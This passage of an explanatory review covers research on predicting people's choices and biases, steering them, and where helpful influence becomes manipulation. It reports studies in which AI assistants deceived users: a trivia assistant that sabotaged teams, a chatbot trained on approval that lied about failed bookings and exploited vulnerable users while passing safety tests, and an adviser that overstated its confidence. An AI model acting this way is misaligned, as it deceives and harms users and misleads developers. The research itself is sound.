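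The stakes were tiny. Among the people who faced the winning program, those with little preference for either side collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6. Each reward was worth a cent, so the bias cost the rest about 3 cents per person. People might consider the alternative more carefully if they could lose a month's pay.

### An assistant that misled its team

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compares good and bad prediction more directly. In the study, 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students discussed their answers and the assistant's, then divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so it did best by trusting the right members.

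For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and 75 percent accurate. For the other 15, unknown to the students, it chose between right and wrong answers to damage the team, using a model of how the students' trust would change. For 12 teams, the model was a cognitive model, a simple formula in which trust depends on past successes and failures. For the other 13, it was a neural network trained on earlier behavior.

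Scores fell under both assistants, but the decline was significant only with the machine-learned model (p < 0.01), not with the cognitive model (p = 0.12). With only 12 teams, the second result is poor evidence that the cognitive version was harmless. The direct comparison between the two attacks is more informative, and it showed that the machine-learned one lowered scores more (p < 0.05).

The machine-learned model better predicted how teams would distribute their points, so the result fits the claim that better prediction gives more power to harm. But the two assistants also differed in planning horizon and objective, and either difference could have contributed to the gap in damage. The assistant with the cognitive model planned over the whole game and tried to maximize the difference between the team's score with and without it. Its objective also penalized the ratio of right to wrong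 answers. The assistant with the machine-learned model looked five rounds ahead and tried to minimize the team's score.

The cognitive model was also a weak comparison because it predicted the distribution of points less accurately than a rule that gave everyone an equal share. No team had an assistant that gave wrong answers at random, so the study can't separate the damage done by modeling trust from the damage done by an assistant that is often wrong.

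Together, the experiments support the narrower claim that a badly wrong model of people gives little power to steer them, and that replacing it with a roughly correct one can help a lot. There is much less evidence that further gains in accuracy add more, and the contest suggests that a good qualitative insight can provide much of the power to steer people. Steering also requires accurate predictions of treatment effects, which a model that scores well on predicting individual choices may not provide.

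### Steering that nobody planned

A system can learn to steer people without anyone giving it a model of human choice. If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, V in the formula becomes approval, and training searches for replies that increase it. The chatbot produces varied replies, users rate them, and training makes the replies they approve of more likely. This reinforces replies that gain approval by exploiting a user's weakness along with the helpful ones.

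In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs up or down from users played by other language models. The four settings were conversations about personal problems, bookings made with a faulty tool, advice about whether to try something harmful, and political questions. At the start, the model behaved well in almost all cases, apart from some of the advice. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users' harmful wishes, told them that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of bad decisions, and agreed with extreme political views.

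The harm could also be selective. In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only some users responsive to harmful validation. Even when only 2 percent of users were responsive, the model learned to recognize and exploit them while treating the others properly.

An example with invented approval rates shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that 98 percent of users approve of an honest reply 70 percent of the time and a harmful one 10 percent of the time, while the other 2 percent, the vulnerable users, approve of an honest reply 50 percent of the time and a harmful one 90 percent of the time. If everyone gets an honest reply, average approval is 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.696. If everyone gets a harmful one, it drops to 0.116. But if only the vulnerable users get the harmful reply, it rises to 0.704. The gain is small, but approval among the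 other users doesn't fall, so training for approval would favor this targeting.

Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

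The main weakness of this work is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setup was unrealistic, and argue only that a minority of real users may give this kind of feedback. The vulnerable users were also easy to spot, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Few real users would say this about themselves, though a long chat history might reveal it.

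Later work on real ratings found a milder effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for sycophancy in three large collections of human judgments about chatbot replies. They define sycophancy as agreement where the user needs correction or resistance. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as when the user was right.

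There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compare them. The preference seems to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and for what purpose. These averages weaken the idea that people generally teach chatbots to flatter them. They can't rule out the problem that Williams and colleagues described, because a vulnerable 2 percent of users would hardly affect an average.

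Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure toward inappropriate agreement. Developers increasingly have one model grade another, and grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points in a small model, compared with instructions that played those values down. Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, even without training on that user's approval.

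*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' long-term well-being, points to updates that OpenAI released and then withdrew because they were overly flattering. A developer can therefore miss the problem before release but notice it afterward. Developers can now use simulated users to look for such effects, but they can also train models on those users' responses. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) notes a growing body of work that sees promise in this kind of training. A model trained to please simulated users could learn to exploit more human weaknesses as the simulation gets better at reproducing them.

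### What steering needs besides prediction

In all of these experiments, the steerer had advantages it would often lack elsewhere, including control over what people see. Dezfouli and colleagues decided every reward in the squares task, and participants had no options outside it. A shop controls its checkout page but not the reviews a customer reads beforehand, and a political campaign competes with other campaigns.

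This may be partly why steering looks so much stronger in the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average nudge effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their own program had an effect of 1.16. The two figures measure different things, and some nudges do much better than the average. For example, they cite a study in which making organ donation the default raised willingness to donate by 16 to 57 percent. They regard their program's effect as a lower bound because they could still improve the design. That may be true for the same task, but it is weak evidence about settings where the program controls less.

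Feedback also helps with steering, though it isn't always necessary. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting to each choice raised the correct model's result from 64 to 70 percent. The assistant in the trivia game needed to know immediately which answers were right. Musaffar and colleagues think this requirement makes their attack largely ineffective in the real world, where it is often unclear whether an answer is right, or takes time to find out. But the adversary that rearranged symbols never saw a response, and a shop can tick a box in advance without learning anything about the customer.

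Steering also works better if people don't change their behavior in response to it. Ho and Griffiths warn engineers that people respond to the system they are using, so a model fitted before the system existed may become inaccurate. A participant in *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating* noticed that an app kept recommending the same type of person, and deliberately liked other types to see what would happen. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and from then on used it only for practical tasks.

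Adaptation is an unreliable defense, however. The trivia teams learned to distrust the assistant only after it had lost them points. People who faced the pattern-based program became more biased through most of the session, because trying to understand the system made them steerable. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the program's designers got the idea of using patterns when they tested earlier schedules on colleagues, who kept saying that they had figured out the logic.

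To adapt, people also have to find out that something went wrong and meet the same system again. A trivia player sees the right answer at the end of every round, but someone who buys a worthless warranty at a checkout may find out only if the product breaks.

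## Why helping people can require a model of their errors

To help people, an assistant has to know what they want, and it infers much of this from what they do. But people make systematic errors. If the assistant treats those errors as deliberate choices, it will misjudge what people want and help them get something else. So a helpful system may need a model of human error just as much as a manipulative one does.

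The argument doesn't cover every kind of help. An assistant told to book the 9:15 train has little to infer. But many systems act on people's behavior without being given instructions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of social networking sites, which use a person's past behavior to select the stories, advertisements and contacts they see.

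### A task that never gets done

Suppose a woman has an insurance claim to file. Filing it takes 10 units of effort that day and brings a benefit worth 15 later, so it is worth doing. But she gives anything in the future only 60 percent of its full weight. Today the benefit feels like 0.6 × 15 = 9, which is less than 10, so she puts the claim off. Filing it tomorrow looks better, because both the effort and the benefit are still in the future, and 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3. She sincerely plans to do it tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, she compares 9 with 10 again and puts it off again.

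An assistant that assumes she is rational will infer that the benefit is worth less than 10 to her, since she could have had it for 10 and declined. It might stop reminding her. An assistant with the right model of her bias would infer only that 0.6 times the benefit is less than 10, which puts the benefit below about 16.7. Her plan to file tomorrow implies that it is above 10. The true value of 15 lies in this range, so the assistant has good reason to help. If it fills in part of the form and reduces her effort from 10 to 8, she will file the claim today, because 9 is more than 8. (Promising her a payout that is actually uncertain might work too, but only by misleading her.)

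A company that doesn't want her to cancel a subscription can use the same arithmetic. If it makes cancelling take 10 units of effort instead of 8, she will keep paying while always intending to cancel.

Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help. Most methods for inferring preferences assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often, but not always. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70 percent chance to her doing a task on a given day if she wants it done and a 30 percent chance if she doesn't, and starts with even odds. After one postponement, the odds are 7 to 3 that she doesn't want it done. After five in a row, they are almost 70 to 1. Because her error is systematic, more observations only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

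Evans and colleagues make the same point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they value. Their method infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is the strength of the bias. Such discounting produces the same kind of reversal as in the insurance example.

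One test of inferring preferences from biased choices used a simulated person who walks through a small town to find a meal. The person prefers a vegetarian café from a distance, but the route passes a donut store, which becomes more tempting up close. A "naive" person doesn't foresee the temptation and gives in. A "sophisticated" one foresees it and takes a longer route. After three trips, two ending at a donut store and one at the café, a method that modeled this bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat a choice that didn't fit as noise.

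A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depended on how much random noise the method expected. In a separate experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such walks, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People evidently allow for some biases when they interpret others, although Liu and colleagues found that they tend to assume choices between gambles are rational.

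### Predicting choices is not enough

Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models from inverse models. A forward model predicts someone's actions from assumptions about their beliefs, goals and desires. An inverse model infers those beliefs, goals and desires from the actions. An inverse model usually contains a forward model, because interpreting why someone postponed a task, for example, requires some idea of how a person who wanted it done would behave.

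Forward models improve with data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 contest to predict choices between gambles, in which entrants had only 90 pairs to learn from and psychological theories tended to beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network later beat every existing theory, although a mixture of the classic theories did equally well with far less data. But a network that turns descriptions of gambles directly into choices doesn't separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

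The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He calls inferring what the person wants from this table the "easy goal inference problem" because real systems have much less to work with, but he considers even this version wide open. A system that used a perfect forward model of the woman with the insurance claim to act for her would postpone the claim forever, as she does. To do better, it would have to know which parts of her behavior to disregard, which is why Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair."

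He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company, and suspects that fully describing how people depart from rationality would be as hard as fully describing their behavior.

### Why behavior fits any set of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot settle the question. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns those rewards into behavior and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behavior is the policy π, so

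p(R) = π

An observer can see only the person's behavior, π. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces π by ignoring the rewards and always outputting π. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π completely. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the behavior makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

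When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this preference doesn't solve the problem. The table applies their argument to the woman with the insurance claim.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The benefit, at a reasonable cost in effort | Gives later benefits 60% of their weight |
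| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Behaves this way whatever the rewards |
| The reverse of the first row | The reverse of the first row |

All four explanations predict the same actions. The second and third are about as simple as any explanation can be, since each adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it takes very little code to negate both the rewards and the planner, and the two minus signs cancel. An assistant that settled on the fourth would try to prevent everything she wants. Her statement that she wants to file the claim doesn't rule out the fourth, because speaking is also an action, and someone who always chose the opposite of what she wanted would say the same thing.

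Parts of the argument are less certain than the basic proof. The result about simplicity holds only for programming languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than those in the second and third rows, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For example, a full account would have to explain why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

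People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely act to defeat their own goals. Their conclusion seems right, and it makes their result less discouraging, because an assistant's designer can build such assumptions in. But the designer can't check them against behavior alone, and people don't agree on all of them. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a classic decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

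### What extra assumptions buy

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well neural networks could infer rewards from simulated people's behavior, given a few assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind was perfectly rational, five had biases such as hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these.

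All the methods that learned a bias assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. One was also given some tasks in which the person's rewards were known. Another started by assuming the person was close to rational and adjusted from there. The table's middle column shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method correctly predicted the person's next action after the walls had moved.

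| Assumption about the person | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% | 59% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% | 59% |
| Rewards known on some tasks | 89.5% | 60% |
| Close to rational | 86.4% | 61% |
| Plans consistently, nothing more | 2.6% | 69% |

The method with the weakest assumptions predicted the person's actions best but recovered almost nothing of what the person wanted. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, occurring in a working system. So a company could predict its customers' choices very well and still have very little idea of what would be good for them.

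Either extra assumption raised the result from almost nothing to nearly 90 percent. Shah and colleagues still had reservations about learning biases from data, because the networks planned poorly. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planner with the correct model recovered 98.1 percent of the possible reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered 86.9 percent.

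The exact planner, which assumed rationality, also recovered between 87 and 99 percent for the five biased people without noise. This counts against the general view that ignoring a bias leads to wrong conclusions about what a person wants. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming rationality often works on these grids because the person eventually reaches the best square, even if by an odd route. Ignoring a bias does much more harm when the bias changes where the person ends up, as it does for someone who never files the claim.

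Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran similar simulations with eight kinds of irrationality. When they treated a biased person as noisily rational, their estimates of what the person wanted could be worse than a guess made without watching the person. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength could still give better estimates than assuming noisy rationality. An assistant may therefore benefit from knowing that a person overweights the present, even if it doesn't know by how much.

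Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can reveal more about a person than rational behavior does, provided that the observer models it correctly. A rational person would file the insurance claim at once whether it brought 15 or 40. The woman who gives later benefits 60 percent of their weight postpones it at 15 but files it at 40, because 0.6 × 40 = 24. An observer who knows her bias can therefore tell the two cases apart. At their most informative strength, seven of the eight irrationalities revealed more than rational behavior did, and the exception was a version of loss aversion. Chan and colleagues present this result as useful for systems designed to help people, but it is equally useful to a seller who wants to know how much a customer would pay.

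In both sets of simulations, the researchers knew for certain what the person wanted, which no assistant does. Real people can deliberately supply some of that information. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people moved around a grid to reach a goal, and some of them also had to show an observer which squares were good or bad. An algorithm estimated the rewards better from the routes of people who were also showing the observer than from the routes of people who were only doing the task.

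It is also harder to infer what people want while they are still learning, because their errors change as they improve. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that an observer can infer what such a person wants under some assumptions about how they learn, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Predicting mistakes in chess

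Chess avoids most of this difficulty because a coach can assume that the player wants to win, and an engine can measure how far each move falls short of the best one. That makes it a good place to see what predicting errors adds once the goal is known.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict the moves people make in chess. Each network learned from 12 million online games played by people in one band of playing strength. The strongest ordinary engines are far better than any human, and the usual way to make one play at a beginner's level is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. But weakened versions of the engine Stockfish matched human moves only 33 to 41 percent of the time, and the versions that searched least far ahead were no better at predicting weak players. The Maia networks matched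 50.8 to 52.9 percent of moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from.

Later versions of Maia improved on this. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that its single model for all skill levels gained more on errors and blunders than on the best moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1 percent of moves, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia and 53.7 percent for GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, on the same test. No model could get close to 100 percent, because a player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

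Maia also reproduces some known human biases. In *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), it favored captures and checks more than the engine Leela did and made fewer moves at the edges of the board. It did not show a comparable reluctance to move pieces backward, another documented human bias.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict chess blunders, which they defined as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. The network was 67.7 percent accurate when given only the position and 71.7 percent accurate when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. As with other biased choices, groups were easier to predict than individuals. For common positions, a network could predict with 76.9 percent accuracy whether more than a tenth of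 the people who faced them would blunder.

A coach could use these forecasts together with an ordinary engine. The engine finds the best move in a position, and Maia estimates which move a player of a given level will make. Where the two differ, the student probably has something to learn. An engine alone can list every mistake in a game, but it can't distinguish the mistakes players at that level usually make from slips. Monroe and colleagues list tutoring as one use of such models.

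The forecasts can also be tailored to a particular student. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that an earlier method needed 5,000 games by a player before it predicted that player better than Maia did. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), a newer method, Maia4All, adapts to a player's style with as few as 20 games. Online games are often public, so an opponent could collect 20 of them as easily as a coach could.

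### Setting traps

Suppose a player can choose between a sound move and a trap. The sound move gives a 55 percent chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The trap gives a 45 percent chance if the opponent finds the right answer and 85 percent if not. If a model predicts that this opponent will go wrong 40 percent of the time, the trap is worth 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 85 = 61 percent, so it is the better choice. If the prediction is 10 percent, the trap is worth 49 percent and the player should avoid it. A coach who saw the 40 percent prediction for a student would have the student practice the position.

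Chess programs already use human weaknesses in this way. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has bots that start a game without a knight, a rook or a queen. According to Lichess, the site that hosts them, these bots choose moves that exploit human play instead of looking for the best move against perfect defense. For example, Leela will avoid exchanging pieces even if this objectively worsens its position, because exchanges usually favor the player with more material and a crowded board leaves more room for human error. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how the project moved its four odds bots to a network specialized for these games.

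*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that the bots learned from a model of human play in general and suggests that they could improve by studying a particular opponent's past games. It also describes a weakness that has little to do with the position on the board, which is that people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they do against other humans. Because Leela is also an extremely strong engine, its wins don't show how much the model of human play contributes.

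### Whether predicted errors lead to better help

Predicting someone's error helps them only if something can be done about it. In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, two framing effects were less than half as large after the easy conversation as after the demanding one, which is some evidence that a change in presentation can reduce a bias.

This difference probably overstates what a designer could achieve, because the demanding conversation was deliberately hard. The difference also didn't depend on predictions about individuals. Pilli and Nallur relied on the general idea that mental effort makes some biases worse, and they gave everyone in a group the same kind of conversation. They didn't test whether a chatbot that predicts a user's bias can reduce it.

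Earlier work that they cite also used general knowledge of biases. In one study, a chatbot left something open at the end of its answers, which led users to ask more follow-up questions and reflect for longer. More reflection may reduce bias, but it isn't the same as less bias. In another study, chatbots and robots used status quo bias and social conformity to encourage environmentally friendly behavior, and were more persuasive than humans. This may well have helped the environment, but it used people's biases instead of reducing them.

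General knowledge may often be enough. Suppose a warning prevents half of people's errors but leads one in 20 of those who would have chosen correctly to choose wrongly. Suppose also that a model can predict, with 72 percent accuracy, who is about to make an error, which is roughly the accuracy for predicting chess blunders. The table shows the share of people who would end up making an error.

| No warning | Warn everyone | Warn only those predicted to err |
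|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 26% |
| 5% | 7% | 4.5% |

When the error is common, warning everyone is better than warning only the people the model flags, because the model would miss more than a quarter of those who need the warning. When the error is rare, warning everyone does more harm than good, while the targeted warning helps slightly. These numbers are invented, but a trial could measure the real ones by comparing no warning, the same warning for everyone, and a warning given only when a model predicts an error.

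The result would depend heavily on how well the model can distinguish between people. In some of Pilli and Nallur's groups, GPT-4.1 gave the same prediction for everyone, so it would have warned either everyone in the group or no one.

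## Where helpful influence ends and manipulation begins

An assistant that predicts someone's error can warn them, or it can change a default, a number or the timing of a message so that they make the better choice without a warning. Whether the second approach counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers don't agree on one.

On the simplest account, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits flaws in a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this is hard to make precise. If "bypassing" means that reasoning plays no part, even a guilt trip doesn't qualify. If it covers every influence other than rational argument, dressing well for a job interview is manipulation, because one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is normally like.

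### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making weaknesses. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits framing well, since people rarely notice it, but doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though the target usually knows what is going on.

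In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. In this account, the influencer's own opinion determines what counts as falling short, so a quack who sincerely believes in a remedy doesn't manipulate anyone by praising it. Other philosophers apply an objective standard. In 2025, Noggle widened his definition to any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's own better judgment.

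The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce the idea of nudges, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation (*Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, 2015). Without the word "sufficiently," a friend's cheerful tone of voice would count as manipulation. Barnhill (2016) questions this definition, partly because someone can tamper with responses that don't call for deliberation, such as an immediate liking for a food. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein describes manipulation as a form of trickery, which brings him closer to Noggle's view.

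*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four features of manipulation instead of a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if its behavior can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One test for harm that the paper discusses is whether the person would have been better off without the influence.

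Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are all imperfect tests for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Covertness is hard to measure because people may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, someone has to decide which changes are bad and estimate how the person would have changed anyway. But if all intentional influence counted as manipulation, regardless of harm, then a program that chooses math exercises to help students learn would be manipulative.

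### The same cases under each definition

Here are four cases of influence. An employer enrolls workers in a pension automatically and lets them opt out. A surgeon who favors an operation tells the patient that 90 percent of people survive it and doesn't mention that 10 percent die. An app sends reminders late in the evening because people agree to more when they are tired. An AI adviser overstates its confidence because people give its advice too little weight.

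The table applies the definitions to these cases. Sunstein discusses defaults himself, but most of the other entries are a matter of interpretation.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Features (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension | No, if the employer explains it | No, unless it causes a mistake | No, if opting out is easy | Intended, open, usually harmless |
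| Survival rate only | Probably | Depends on the surgeon's beliefs | Mildly | Intended, partly covert, harm unclear |
| Reminder for the tired | Yes, if the reason for the timing is hidden | Depends on its purpose | Probably | Covert, harm depends on its purpose |
| Exaggerated confidence | Yes | Yes, a false belief about the advice | Yes | Intended, covert, answers improve |

Sunstein gives two main reasons why defaults aren't manipulative. Some default has to apply, and people reject the ones they dislike if opting out is easy. The first reason is weak. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The second reason is better because it wouldn't excuse the bump, which the rival had no way to decline. But it would excuse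 a shop that uses a plainly visible, pre-ticked box to add a worthless warranty.

Sunstein can still condemn the warranty, because he separately asks whether the influencer is well informed and well meaning. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, he recommends separating what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it is justified. His own examples show that this is hard. He thinks a government campaign about what people lose by wasting energy probably isn't manipulative, because they can still weigh the effects. But he finds it reasonable to say that banks manipulated customers by urging them not to lose their overdraft protection. Both messages emphasize a loss, and the clearest difference is whom they benefit.

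The surgeon's patient hears the survival rate but probably doesn't notice the effect of the wording. On Noggle's 1996 account, the same sentence may or may not be manipulative depending on what the surgeon believes, because a surgeon who thinks the death rate would frighten the patient out of all proportion is trying to prevent a fault in the patient's response. Sunstein discusses a similar case in which officials warn that a risk of death will triple, when it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He considers this at least mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves many lives. The surgeon could simply say that out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. A surgeon who won't say this because some patients would then decline the operation is relying on the wording to get their consent.

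The reminder's purpose matters more than its timing. Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, has suggested that worn-down willpower can lead people to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. To the extent that this happens, a late-night offer to renew a subscription exploits it. But a late-night reminder to take a tablet helps someone do what they already want to do and might forget. Noggle's definition explains this difference best, because the tablet reminder corrects a lapse of attention.

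The bad version can arise without anyone intending it. Like a chatbot trained on users' approval, a program that keeps whichever time gets the most acceptances may settle on the late evening by itself. Some philosophers would call this manipulation without intent, while others would call it manipulation only in a looser sense. A third view blames the designers for not taking enough care. That view is the most useful for developers because it gives them a reason to check what their program has learned.

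### An adviser that exaggerates on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, built and tested an overconfident adviser. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions. Depending on the task, they judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census details. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move the slider. Confidence in a right answer raised their pay, and confidence in a wrong one lowered it.

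The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, so answers reported with 70 percent confidence were right about 70 percent of the time. The advice was right on 78 to 90 percent of questions, depending on the task, while people on their own were right on 64 to 73 percent. Even so, the 246 people who first received it changed their responses only about half the time.

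Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train a model of how people take advice. One small neural network predicted whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and another predicted how far they would move. The researchers then looked for the way of reporting confidence that would make the simulated people's final answers most accurate. If *p* is the adviser's true confidence in its preferred answer, and *A* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the reported confidence is

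1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the adviser's report is honest. Raising only β, to 1, would turn 60 percent confidence into 80 percent and 90 percent into 96 percent, without changing which answer the adviser prefers. The fitted β was large, so even weak advice looked fairly confident.

New participants were then randomly assigned to receive either the honest or the exaggerated advice. Among Americans, exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only two tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. Only about 25 people did each version of a task, but the improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

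Exaggeration helped because the advice was usually better than people's own judgment. In simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was 85 percent accurate, but 0.7 points when it was 75 percent accurate. The method also exaggerates wrong advice, so some people become more confident in a wrong answer even though the average improves.

### Whether better answers excuse a false report

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their adviser can mislead the user and say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They suggest viewing it as a nudge. That label is too generous because the adviser, unlike an ordinary default, gives the user false information by reporting 80 percent when its own estimate is 60.

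A false number that improves one decision can spoil another. Suppose a second opinion is worth its price whenever the chance of error is above 25 percent. At a true confidence of 60 percent, the chance of error is 40 percent, so the user should pay for one. A user who reads 80 percent will think the chance of error is 20 percent and not buy one. The experiment measured only the accuracy and confidence of the final answers, so it couldn't detect this kind of harm.

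The benefit may also disappear once people learn that the adviser exaggerates. Suppose an undecided person starts at 50 percent and moves halfway toward whatever the adviser reports. If the adviser's true confidence is 70 percent, an honest report moves the person to 60, while a report of 90 moves them to 70, which is the right level. Once they learn that the adviser adds 20 points, they subtract 20 and end up at 60 again. If they then apply the same discount to an honest adviser who reports 70, they will read it as 50 and ignore the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time, and their participants had little chance of noticing the exaggeration because they received no feedback on individual questions.

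A common view among philosophers is that there is always a presumption against manipulation, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Few think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. If the presumption can be outweighed, better answers could excuse a false report when the stakes are high and no honest method works as well. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't compare their adviser with an honest alternative, such as telling people that most users give this advice too little weight, so a gain of a few points is a weak justification for the false number.

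Consent would be a better excuse for manipulation. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him quit drinking. Similarly, a user could ask a model to exaggerate its confidence, much as some people set their clocks fast to avoid being late.

### Four tests of acceptable influence

One test is whether the influencer could tell the person what they are doing. The exaggerating adviser does badly because the exaggeration works only if people believe the number, while an employer can openly explain a pension default. But openness isn't enough. Sunstein points out that people could still fairly object to subliminal advertising if a movie chain announced it, and nagging is also done openly.

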